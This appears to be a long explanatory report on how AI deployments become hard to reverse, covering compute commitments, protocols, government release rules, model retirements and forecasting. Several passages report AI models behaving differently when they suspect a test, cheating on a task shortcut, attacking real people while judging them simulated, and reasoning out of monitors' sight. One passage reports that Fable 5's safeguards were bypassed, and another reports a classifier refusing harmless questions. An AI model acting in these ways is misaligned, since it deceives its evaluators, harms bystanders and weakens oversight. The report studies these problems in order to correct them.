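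Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new phrasings. According to the curves Zhu and colleagues fitted, a typical regular user had made about 14 kinds of request after 20 sessions but had used only three or four kinds of phrasing, most of them already in use after about five sessions. Users also didn't converge on a common style, which they might have done if experience were teaching everyone the best way to ask.

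Early phrasing strongly predicted later phrasing. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This difference could arise because some people are simply more polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each person a separate baseline in their statistical model. But whether someone said "please" early on is also a fixed fact about that person, so the method can't really separate a habit formed in the first week from a lifelong one. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

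Even if the early sessions do form the habit, it doesn't seem hard to break. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available on the same site. Their phrasing changed again, about as much as a new user's does. This is path dependence only in Sewell's broad sense, since the habit seems easy to reverse.

### When checking is a cost to one and a benefit to all

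People also decide how carefully to check an AI's answers. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies, from reconstructing the AI's argument oneself to accepting its answer by default. Users switch between them depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Those who mainly want to produce a lot tend to settle on accepting the answer by default. Errors are hard to notice in fluent text, and people who rarely check have few chances to learn that they should check more.

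Hila describes the result of many people doing this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The paper is theoretical, but an invented example shows the logic. Ten colleagues each write a report that all ten will use. Checking a report takes its author two hours and saves each of the ten half an hour of dealing with mistakes. An author who checks loses an hour and a half overall, so nobody checks. If everyone checked, each person would spend two hours and save five.

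Hila calls the outcome "sociotechnical lock-in", and it fits the definition because one careful person can't change it alone. However, the remedy in this example is fairly simple, since a manager can require everyone to check and the whole group gains. Hila also looks to institutional rules and shared standards. The problem is much harder between organisations, where no manager has authority over all the people who rely on one another's work.

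### Spending promised until 2045

AI companies have also committed to very large future spending. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for a stock market listing. An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About half the total falls due after 2030, and nobody knows what AI models will need by then.

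EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the first year. To meet its commitments, the company needs to keep growing or keep raising money.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is conditional or can be terminated. But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes. Even a contract that can't be terminated can be renegotiated, particularly if the customer would otherwise go bankrupt.

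These commitments make it more expensive for Anthropic to slow down. A company that delays a product for a year loses a year's revenue from it, and once it has signed, it also has to pay for computers that it isn't fully using. The commitments don't tie Anthropic to any particular model, because a data centre can run whatever its owner loads onto it. Paul David advised putting off irreversible commitments until more is known, but a company that waits might find that its rivals have bought all the capacity.

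Physical infrastructure also binds people who never agreed to it, such as those who share its electricity and water. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the mechanisms that can amplify AI's environmental harm, and recommends that governments require an assessment before major infrastructure expansion. Its evidence is a literature review and six interviews, so it can't show how large the effect is, but an assessment is clearly more useful before anything is built.

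### Software that fits one maker's chips

Much of the world's AI software runs best on chips from one company, Nvidia. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips, and researchers have built on it ever since. Most of them now write in more general frameworks, such as PyTorch, that can in principle run on other chips. But these frameworks rely on small routines that specialists have tuned to a particular chip's memory and circuits. Without equally good routines for a rival chip, the same program may run correctly on that chip but too slowly to be worth using.

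Whether it pays to write those routines depends mostly on how much a company spends on computing. Suppose that moving to another chip costs $20 million in engineering and cuts computing bills by 10%. A company that spends $10 million a year would need 20 years to recover the cost, while one that spends $70 billion would need about a day. The largest developers spread their work across several kinds of chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Smaller companies mostly have to wait for someone else to do the engineering, although AI that can rewrite code should make that work cheaper.

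Nvidia's position is a fairly ordinary example of increasing returns, and it is probably weakening at the top of the market. A developer with three chip suppliers can bargain with each of them, though it still needs to get an enormous number of chips from someone.

### A common plug for agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, so they need a way to connect to it. If ten AI applications each need a separate connection to 100 tools, programmers must write 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, they need only 110, one for each application and each tool. Anthropic introduced such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months.

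In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP over to a foundation that no single AI company controls. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through the protocol. MCP's software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, but automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of users. Direct competitors have also agreed to use MCP, which is stronger evidence that it has become a standard, because each of them could have promoted its own protocol.

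The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to external tools, already has increasing returns. Each new tool makes it more useful to applications, and each new application makes it more useful to people who build tools. Its designers, like those of internet addresses, had to settle the basic design early. They added a standard way to authorise access only in 2025, several months after launch.

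Still, MCP should be easier to replace than the Internet Protocol. A typical MCP server is a thin layer over an existing interface, and programmers could add another beside it. The client and server also agree on a protocol version when they connect. One new difficulty is that a model chooses which tool to use by reading a description in ordinary language, so rewording that description can change what an agent does even if every program involved works exactly as before. As more agents rely on a tool, its owner may become reluctant to correct even the wording of its description.

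### A voluntary framework that works as a licence

Rules about AI are also beginning to accumulate. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing system.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the voluntary framework has become a requirement in practice. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After that, a developer deciding whether to volunteer had to consider what might happen if it didn't. The framework needed no penalty of its own because export law already supplied one. In the terms used by scholars of institutions,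 officials added a new layer of rules and converted an old rule to support it.

The industry had expected the president to mostly leave it alone. By late June some companies wished for a return to the previous administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Heath (2026) had already objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided the ordinary rulemaking process, in which agencies publish a proposal and answer comments.

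The government has not published the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain it. Bot Mutiny reports that the government has since identified a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026 and claimed the right to withhold it. So outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or what a developer must do to satisfy it.

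Legally, this framework is one of the easiest arrangements to reverse, because a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Reversing it would be much harder for Congress, which would have to override a veto if the president objected. The secrecy probably also makes the framework more durable, since companies can hardly challenge a requirement they can't cite, and legislators can't amend it without having read it. But the framework is only a few months old, and there is no good evidence yet that agencies or companies have built much on it.

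### What is loose and what is tightening

The layers differ most in who would have to act to reverse them:

| Choice | Who could reverse it | Likely time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model inside a product | The company that makes the product | Days to about six months | Loose, but tightening for long tasks |
| How people phrase requests | Each user | A few sessions | Loose |
| The chips a developer uses | The developer, if it is large enough | Probably months or more | Loosening for the largest |
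| The US testing framework | The president, or a very large majority in Congress | A day, or indefinitely | Loose in law, tightening in practice |
| The protocol that agents use | Many competing companies together | Unknown | Tightening |
| Skills people no longer practise | Each person, with time to relearn | Unknown, perhaps years | Probably tightening |
| Promised spending | The developer and its suppliers | Up to 19 years | Tightening |
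| Published weights | Nobody | Never | Permanent |

The times for skills and chips are guesses, and the evidence for skills is mostly theoretical. The evidence for the first row is better. It shows that many customers can leave a supplier within months if it raises its prices or a rival improves, so they are not yet trapped with particular models.

So far, companies can switch between models easily, but their dependence on AI is getting harder to reverse. A company that changes models keeps its agents, its protocol and its staff's reliance on AI, and it goes on paying for computing power. In some ways easy switching even makes AI harder to give up, because a company that dislikes one model can find another instead of going back to doing the work itself.

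## How far can anyone predict what a widely deployed AI system will become?

If dependence on AI is getting harder to reverse, it would help to know in advance where it is leading. In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt was fairly pessimistic about predicting this. He argued that AI models, together with the people and software around them, are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts respond to one another and to attempts to steer them, so the methods that make a bridge safe work badly on them.

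### Why steering can backfire

Most of Steinhardt's examples come from outside computing. A city builds new highways to relieve congestion, and the extra room attracts new drivers until the traffic is worse than before. A government caps pollution, and some firms move their factories abroad. The textbook section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* describes how Argentina taxed bachelors around 1900 to encourage marriage. The tax exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down, so bachelors began paying women to say they had rejected them.

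Steinhardt traces these failures to feedback and emergence. Feedback means that the parts of a system keep influencing one another, so their response to a change can cancel or amplify it. Emergence means that the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the behaviour of the parts. During some of the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person passed the virus to about one other. When cases fell, people became less careful and cases rose again, which made people more careful. This kept the number near one, though nobody had chosen it as a target. Many policies had surprisingly little effect because people changed how careful they were in response.

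Engineers usually rely on dependable parts, modules that limit how far a fault can spread, and spares. Steinhardt doubts that any of these is enough. The US government is modular, but its branches adapted to one another and found ways to extend their power, partly through the Commerce Clause. Spares can also protect behaviour that someone wants to remove. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so disabling one may change little.

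Whether a neural network is itself a complex adaptive system in the full sense is less clear, because individual artificial neurons do not pursue goals. Steinhardt suggests that groups of neurons might come to pursue them, much as a compulsion can persist in a person's brain against that person's wishes. This is speculative, and Steinhardt acknowledged in 2023 that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks.

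The claim about a model's surroundings is much easier to accept. Users look for ways around a model's safeguards, and developers respond. If a writing assistant makes one style of prose easier to produce, that style may spread, enter the training data of later models and become even easier to produce. This is another example of increasing returns, and it would happen even if nothing inside the network had a goal.

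### Full doses and sharp cliffs

Some of Steinhardt's safety measures are based on the analogy. A weak dose of antibiotics lets the hardiest bacteria survive and evolve, so doctors try to give enough to kill them all. Similarly, a developer should not train a model under error-prone evaluators and gradually improve them, because the model could learn to fool the weak ones and keep pace as they get better. If oversight is good from the start, the model needs a large jump in ability to deceive its evaluators. One reader objected that nobody will be able to supply such oversight once models are much more capable than their overseers.

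Steinhardt would also avoid feedback loops in which AI rapidly improves itself, not build some systems at all, and train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. Using many different models would help too, since copies of one model share its faults. But Steinhardt concedes that competition among models with different goals could make the overall result worse.

Another recommendation is to grow large safe systems out of small safe ones. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* agrees that this is better than building a large system from scratch, but warns that new behaviour can appear as a system grows.

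### The case for more optimism

Another reader called the argument partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and a system that nobody understands is naturally hard to control. Steinhardt's definition mostly avoids this problem, since it mentions only parts that interact and adapt. Complex adaptive systems also can't be hard to control by definition, because people have brought some of them under fairly good control. But this means that knowing a system is complex and adaptive tells us little about how hard it will be to control.

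The same reader complained that the examples mostly stop after one attempt. A city whose new highway has filled up can try a toll next. There is some evidence that repeated attempts work on AI models. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's model Claude retrained other models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating people's privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the benchmark scores without making the models less capable. However, researchers had already identified these ten failures and built public tests to measure them, and no such test exists for a failure that nobody has noticed.

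Jason Crawford makes a broader case for optimism in *How to tame a complex system* (The Roots of Progress). Infectious disease is a complex system that also evolves. Nobody can predict which germs will land on a surgeon's scalpel, but enough heat kills almost any of them, and nearly all pathogens travel by a few routes, such as food, water, air and insect bites. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics rely on simple facts like these and have cut deaths from infection by orders of magnitude. Crawford admits that bacteria still evolve resistance and new pandemics arise.

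Crawford argues that engineers can manage without predicting a system exactly if they know how much it varies. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so a town has about a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. The town can't know which year a flood will come, but if it knows how high the water could get, it can build the levee higher.

### When there is only one attempt

If each attempt to fix a fault has a 60% chance of working, five independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The argument from feedback therefore applies well to a model that runs on its developer's own computers, where the developer can keep changing it, but hardly applies to published weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

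Even when a developer can still change a model, it may have fewer chances to do so usefully as people build on it. Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that a rule's timing matters as much as its content, because a measure that would have worked early can fail once people have formed habits and made investments around a system. Paz draws on data about engineering students who drop out, not on AI, but the problem is familiar from Portugal's railways.

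Crawford's argument is partly right. An autoclave (a steam steriliser) kills germs that nobody has identified, so a hospital needs no forecast and no second attempt. The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. But people learned about sterilisation from a very large number of infections, and how high to build levees from earlier floods, while AI has no such record yet. Unlike bacteria on a scalpel, an AI agent may also search for gaps in its restrictions.

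The number of attempts anyone gets doesn't affect the charge of circularity. But that charge isn't reassuring, because a badly worded warning about an irreversible step can still be correct.

### Good bets and bad ones

How well anyone can predict a system's future depends on whether its design is already locked in. Before lock-in, small accidents can decide between closely matched designs, as in Arthur's model, so confident predictions of a winner deserve little trust. Once people have built on a design, it will probably persist, at least for a while. National constitutions have a median lifespan of 19 years, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of ending in any one year if the risk is constant. Under that assumption, a forecast that a constitution will survive another year would be right about 96% of the time, but a forecast that it will survive another 19 years would be right only half the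 time.

New uses of a system are harder to predict than which of its features will last. *Against Design* argues that the drafters of the 1787 US Constitution could not even have listed what people would do with the Commerce Clause, and a developer releasing a general-purpose AI model is in much the same position. But it is often possible to see which features have the most dependents, such as the request format that OpenAI made popular. That format will very likely outlast every model that now accepts it, though nobody can say what programs will use it to ask for in 2030.

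### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers also try to shape what a model will do in situations they haven't thought of by training it to behave well in ones they have. Results from 2026 suggest that they can't yet count on this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, finds that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

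Training on one task sometimes changes behaviour on a very different one. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When the models then faced fictional dilemmas themselves in a test, their misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but did not improve the results of separate audits. Anyone who looked only at the test score would have had trouble telling which kind of training had improved behaviour beyond the test.

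### Replaying old conversations

Many safety tests use questions written to be difficult, so they are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a more realistic method. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off before a reply. The new model then writes that reply, and the researchers count the failures.

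In tests on GPT-5 models, this method was right 92% of the time about whether a kind of error would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Its estimates of how often errors would occur were rougher, off by a median factor of 1.5 and by roughly a factor of 10 in the worst cases, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). Suppose a fault occurs 10,000 times in 100 million replies. A typical forecast would be about 6,700 or 15,000, which is good enough for most planning, but a very bad one could be 1,000 or 100,000.

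The researchers also compared the simulation with the simple assumption that a new model would fail as often as the last one. The simulation did clearly better on faults whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results were more mixed across all kinds of fault, since the simple assumption is quite hard to beat when rates have changed little.

The method can also find faults that nobody was looking for. It would have caught GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. But the conversations come from users of an earlier model, so they can't include uses that people invent after the release or show how people will change their requests once they get used to the new model's answers. Steinhardt worries mainly about these later changes.

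### Models that suspect a test

A test also predicts a model's later behaviour less reliably if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes testing in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This awareness can appear quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

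A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes how the model acts. Anthropic's audit therefore measured how often the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice. This happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody can correct the results without that information.

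*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Anyone who had seen only the runs with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of almost five. The factor may well be smaller elsewhere, because the study was a couple of days' work on one task and peralice chose the line that had been the most telling in earlier experiments.

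Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its score substantially, in opposite directions.

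The two findings may be consistent, since peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, a forecaster can't lower every test result by a standard amount. The right correction depends on what the model infers about the test's purpose, and it could raise or lower the result.

A model can also wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad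 behaviour in a test seriously even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as unreal.

### What to track after release

*Predicting LLM safety before release* argues that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". Forecasts of lock-in could be scored after release too, but they would have to cover more than the model's behaviour, which is also getting harder to observe. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may see less of what matters.

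A prediction should start with the number of dependents, meaning the products, procedures and other programs that would stop working if the system disappeared. User counts and downloads are easier to get, but they can overstate or understate how hard a system would be to withdraw. A chatbot with a hundred million casual users may be easier to withdraw than a model that a few hundred hospitals have built into their records. A prediction should also consider which feature each dependent relies on, because those features are the most likely to become hard to change.

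A substitute for an AI model counts only if it can do the same work and would still be available after the model was withdrawn. A customer who kept Cursor as a backup for Moonshot's model might have had no real backup, because Cursor's model derives from Moonshot's. A forecaster should also separate substitutes for one model from substitutes for AI. An organization can have more models to choose from and still become unable to work without AI, as staff lose practice at doing the work themselves.

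A system can't be fully withdrawn until the slowest of its dependents has stopped using it. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for a single model. If its other 24 families of Chinese models took a day each, the average would be about eight days, but the company would still be using a Chinese model for six months. Whether six months is too long depends on how quickly a serious fault could do harm. It may be fine for a model that has become too expensive, but it is far too long for one that is leaking customers' data.

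Finally, a forecaster should ask who gains from keeping the system, and whether they can block its removal or demand compensation for it, as the owners of Britain's coal wagons could. An AI supplier with computing bills due until 2045 has a strong reason to make the system hard to drop, and a manager who has already cut the staff who used to do the work may have one too. Such suppliers and managers also know the most about who depends on the system, what could replace it and how long withdrawing it would take.

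## How can AI deployments be kept open to correction?

Developers learn much about a model's faults only after releasing it, when people have already begun to build on it. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in 1980, and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his description of a technology's early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time its harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

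Because people can't foresee most mistakes, Collingridge advised them to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs to high ones, because an owner who has sunk less money loses less by changing course. This flexibility means giving up some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with this advice.

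### Is the dilemma as bad as it sounds?

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues from history that people have sometimes controlled harmful technologies in time, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new engine emits known pollutants, for example, so regulators can foresee much of the damage before the engine is in use. Regulators acted on car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they largely caught up.

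Nuclear power, one of Collingridge's main examples, went better than he feared for a different reason. Serious accidents are rare and hard to predict, but a few competent organisations run the reactors, so regulators could require several layers of protection at each reactor.

The article lists AI among the harder cases. The term "AI" loosely covers many capabilities whose risks depend heavily on how people use them, so a rule aimed at "AI" may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. By the article's own account, catching up later also works only if the damage builds slowly and people can repair it.

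Other critics think Collingridge drew too sharp a line between early and late, because people go on shaping a technology throughout its development. This describes AI models well when they run on their developer's computers, because the developer can adjust the models every week. To escape the dilemma, *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests keeping regulation flexible and studying early on how several possible futures might unfold. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained who counts as affected by a technology or how those people would get a say.

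### Launch or pilot?

A simple calculation shows when it is better to launch an AI system cautiously. Suppose a developer can launch a system to everyone or run a pilot with a few customers. The developer gains 10 in the first year from a full launch and 2 from a pilot. If the system has a serious flaw, the developer discovers it only after a year and must then remove the system. Removal costs 60 after a full launch, because many customers have built on the system, but only 5 after a pilot.

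If the chance of a flaw is p, a full launch is worth 10 − 60p on average and a pilot is worth 2 − 5p. The two are equal when 55p = 8, so a full launch is better only if the chance of a flaw is below about 15%.

| Chance of a flaw | Value of a full launch | Value of a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 20% | −2 | 1 |
| 30% | −8 | 0.5 |

Later years don't affect the comparison, since a sound system can be in full use from the second year either way.

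Whether a full launch or a pilot is better depends mostly on the cost of removal. If removal after a full launch cost 20 instead of 60, launching would be better as long as the chance of a flaw was below 53%. A developer that makes its system easier to remove can therefore justify launching sooner. But the same threshold applies to a developer that pays only 20 of the 60 and leaves its customers to pay the rest. If the chance of a flaw was between 15% and 53%, that developer would launch even though a pilot would be better for everyone overall.

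The calculation also assumes that a pilot reveals every flaw. Suppose it reveals only half of them. When it misses a flaw, the developer launches fully, gains 10 in the second year and then discovers the flaw at a cost of 60. The threshold rises from 15% to about 25%, because a pilot that misses flaws is worth less. Pilots of AI systems can miss flaws because some harms appear only when many people use a system.

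Delay also does harm. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is also irresponsible. In the example, piloting a system that works well means losing 8 in benefits, and some of the people who go without those benefits may need them badly.

### What a competitor changes

Now suppose there are two developers, each with a 20% chance of a flaw. If one launches while the other runs a pilot, customers worth 4 move to the one that launched. The developer's average result is then:

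| | Rival runs a pilot | Rival launches fully |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs a pilot | 1 | −3 |
| Developer launches fully | 2 | −2 |

Each developer does better by launching, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and each gets −2, when a rule requiring both to run pilots would have given each of them 1. With these numbers, this problem arises when the chance of a flaw is between about 15% and 22%, and the range widens as the customers at stake become more valuable.

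The numbers are invented, but the pattern agrees with research cited in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). That research found that racing makes safety failures more likely and that good outcomes need cooperation that is hard to achieve. Collingridge also saw that competitors may put all their effort into improving the same design, so that nobody has developed an alternative when it turns out badly.

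### GPT-4o leaves twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its eagerness to please. Others told OpenAI they needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

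On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Users had about three months' notice for GPT-5, which OpenAI retired the same day, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI justified the decision by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. This percentage is a poor measure of how much the model mattered to people who could use it, since Thurrott notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If OpenAI's figure includes free users, the share among subscribers was higher.

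*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of the model before they lost access to it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to companies whose software called it directly, so they did not have this problem.

This time the removal lasted, most likely because users had an acceptable alternative. OpenAI had used the complaints to change the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and most users had switched during the six months between the two removals. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but it fits what happened with Python, whose users also moved once they had a workable way to do so.

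*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) includes attachment and reactance among the social mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI. Reactance is people's resistance to losing a choice they used to have. Both can make switching harder, and an engineer who lists only the programs that call a model will miss them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government forced a much faster withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5.21 pm on 12 June the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models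 for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those people could still use the company's older models, including Opus 4.8. The hosting platform Vercel also had to suspend access for its own customers and could not tell them whether the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

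The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. It had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration. Others thought the company had provoked it by advertising how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

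On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. More than 99% of the time, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon found. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and these then go to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users complaining that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and that they would soon have to pay extra to use it.

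The financial cost is unclear. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm", but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for the June shutdown. The forecaster FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion afterwards, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one forecaster's model and measure what investors might fear rather than what customers lost.

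The shutdown is poor evidence of how disruptive it would be to withdraw an established model. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt a business around it, and the model it replaced was still running. The shutdown does show that a withdrawal nobody has prepared for can affect people it wasn't aimed at, since an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would make another order like this less disruptive, but users would have to hand over more personal information.

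David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the order to have a "chilling effect" because other developers would hesitate to release a model that the government might pull. A regulator might want some hesitation. But the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger, and a developer can't respond sensibly to an order without them.

OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw these models only because they ran them on computers they controlled or through partners who complied. They could not have withdrawn the models if they had published the weights.

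### Making a system cheaper to leave

A staged release repeats the pilot with larger and larger groups, so that developers can learn more about the system before many people depend on it. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave an early version to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, and two months later it released Fable 5 to the public. Despite the staged release and thousands of hours of testing, the government found reason to object within three days of the public release. A few selected partners will never try everything that the public tries. Early access also gives them an advantage over competitors who have to wait.

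Versioned interfaces let a customer's program request a particular model by name and keep using it after a newer one is released. The customer can then test the new model before switching, which avoids the sudden breakages that Hyrum's law predicts. But the developer has to run old and new models side by side, and the old model's flaws remain for anyone still using it. Customers may also put off switching for years, as internet providers put off moving to IPv6 once address sharing had eased the shortage of IPv4 addresses.

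An announced retirement date limits that delay. The right amount of notice depends on who is using the model. Fifteen days may be enough for someone who chats with it, but DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one model inside a larger system. OpenAI sensibly makes this distinction by offering organisations a limited transition period for some older models, as *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes. Users also have to believe the date, and OpenAI's retreat in August 2025 may have taught them that protest works. Notice is the wrong tool for a dangerous flaw, though, because the harm continues until the retirement date.

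Rehearsing a withdrawal shows who depends on a system before anyone has to remove it. The officials who ran the ARPANET did this in 1982, when they switched off its old protocol twice. A hospital could do the same by working without its AI system for a day and recording what stopped. It would lose about 0.3% of a year's use, and other things could go wrong, so it would need staff ready to turn the system back on. A rehearsal on a random day has only about a 3% chance of catching a job that runs once a month, so the end of the month would probably be a better choice than a quiet Sunday.

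These measures work best together, since the developer can learn from a rehearsal how much notice its customers need. None of them does much for people who never chose the system, such as patients whose hospital uses it.

### Keeping something to fall back on

A customer with two AI model suppliers can keep operating when one fails. If each is unavailable 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. However, the customer has to test every change on both models and gives up any discount for buying from one company.

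It is a strong assumption that suppliers fail independently. A second supplier protects against a failure only if the failure doesn't also affect that supplier. If the US government barred foreigners from every advanced American model, a French company with two American suppliers would lose both at once.

People's own skills are the last fallback, and keeping them takes more practice than one might expect. With the default settings in Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who hands 80% of tasks to an AI ends up with a skill of only 0.11 out of 1, so occasional practice does not preserve much skill.

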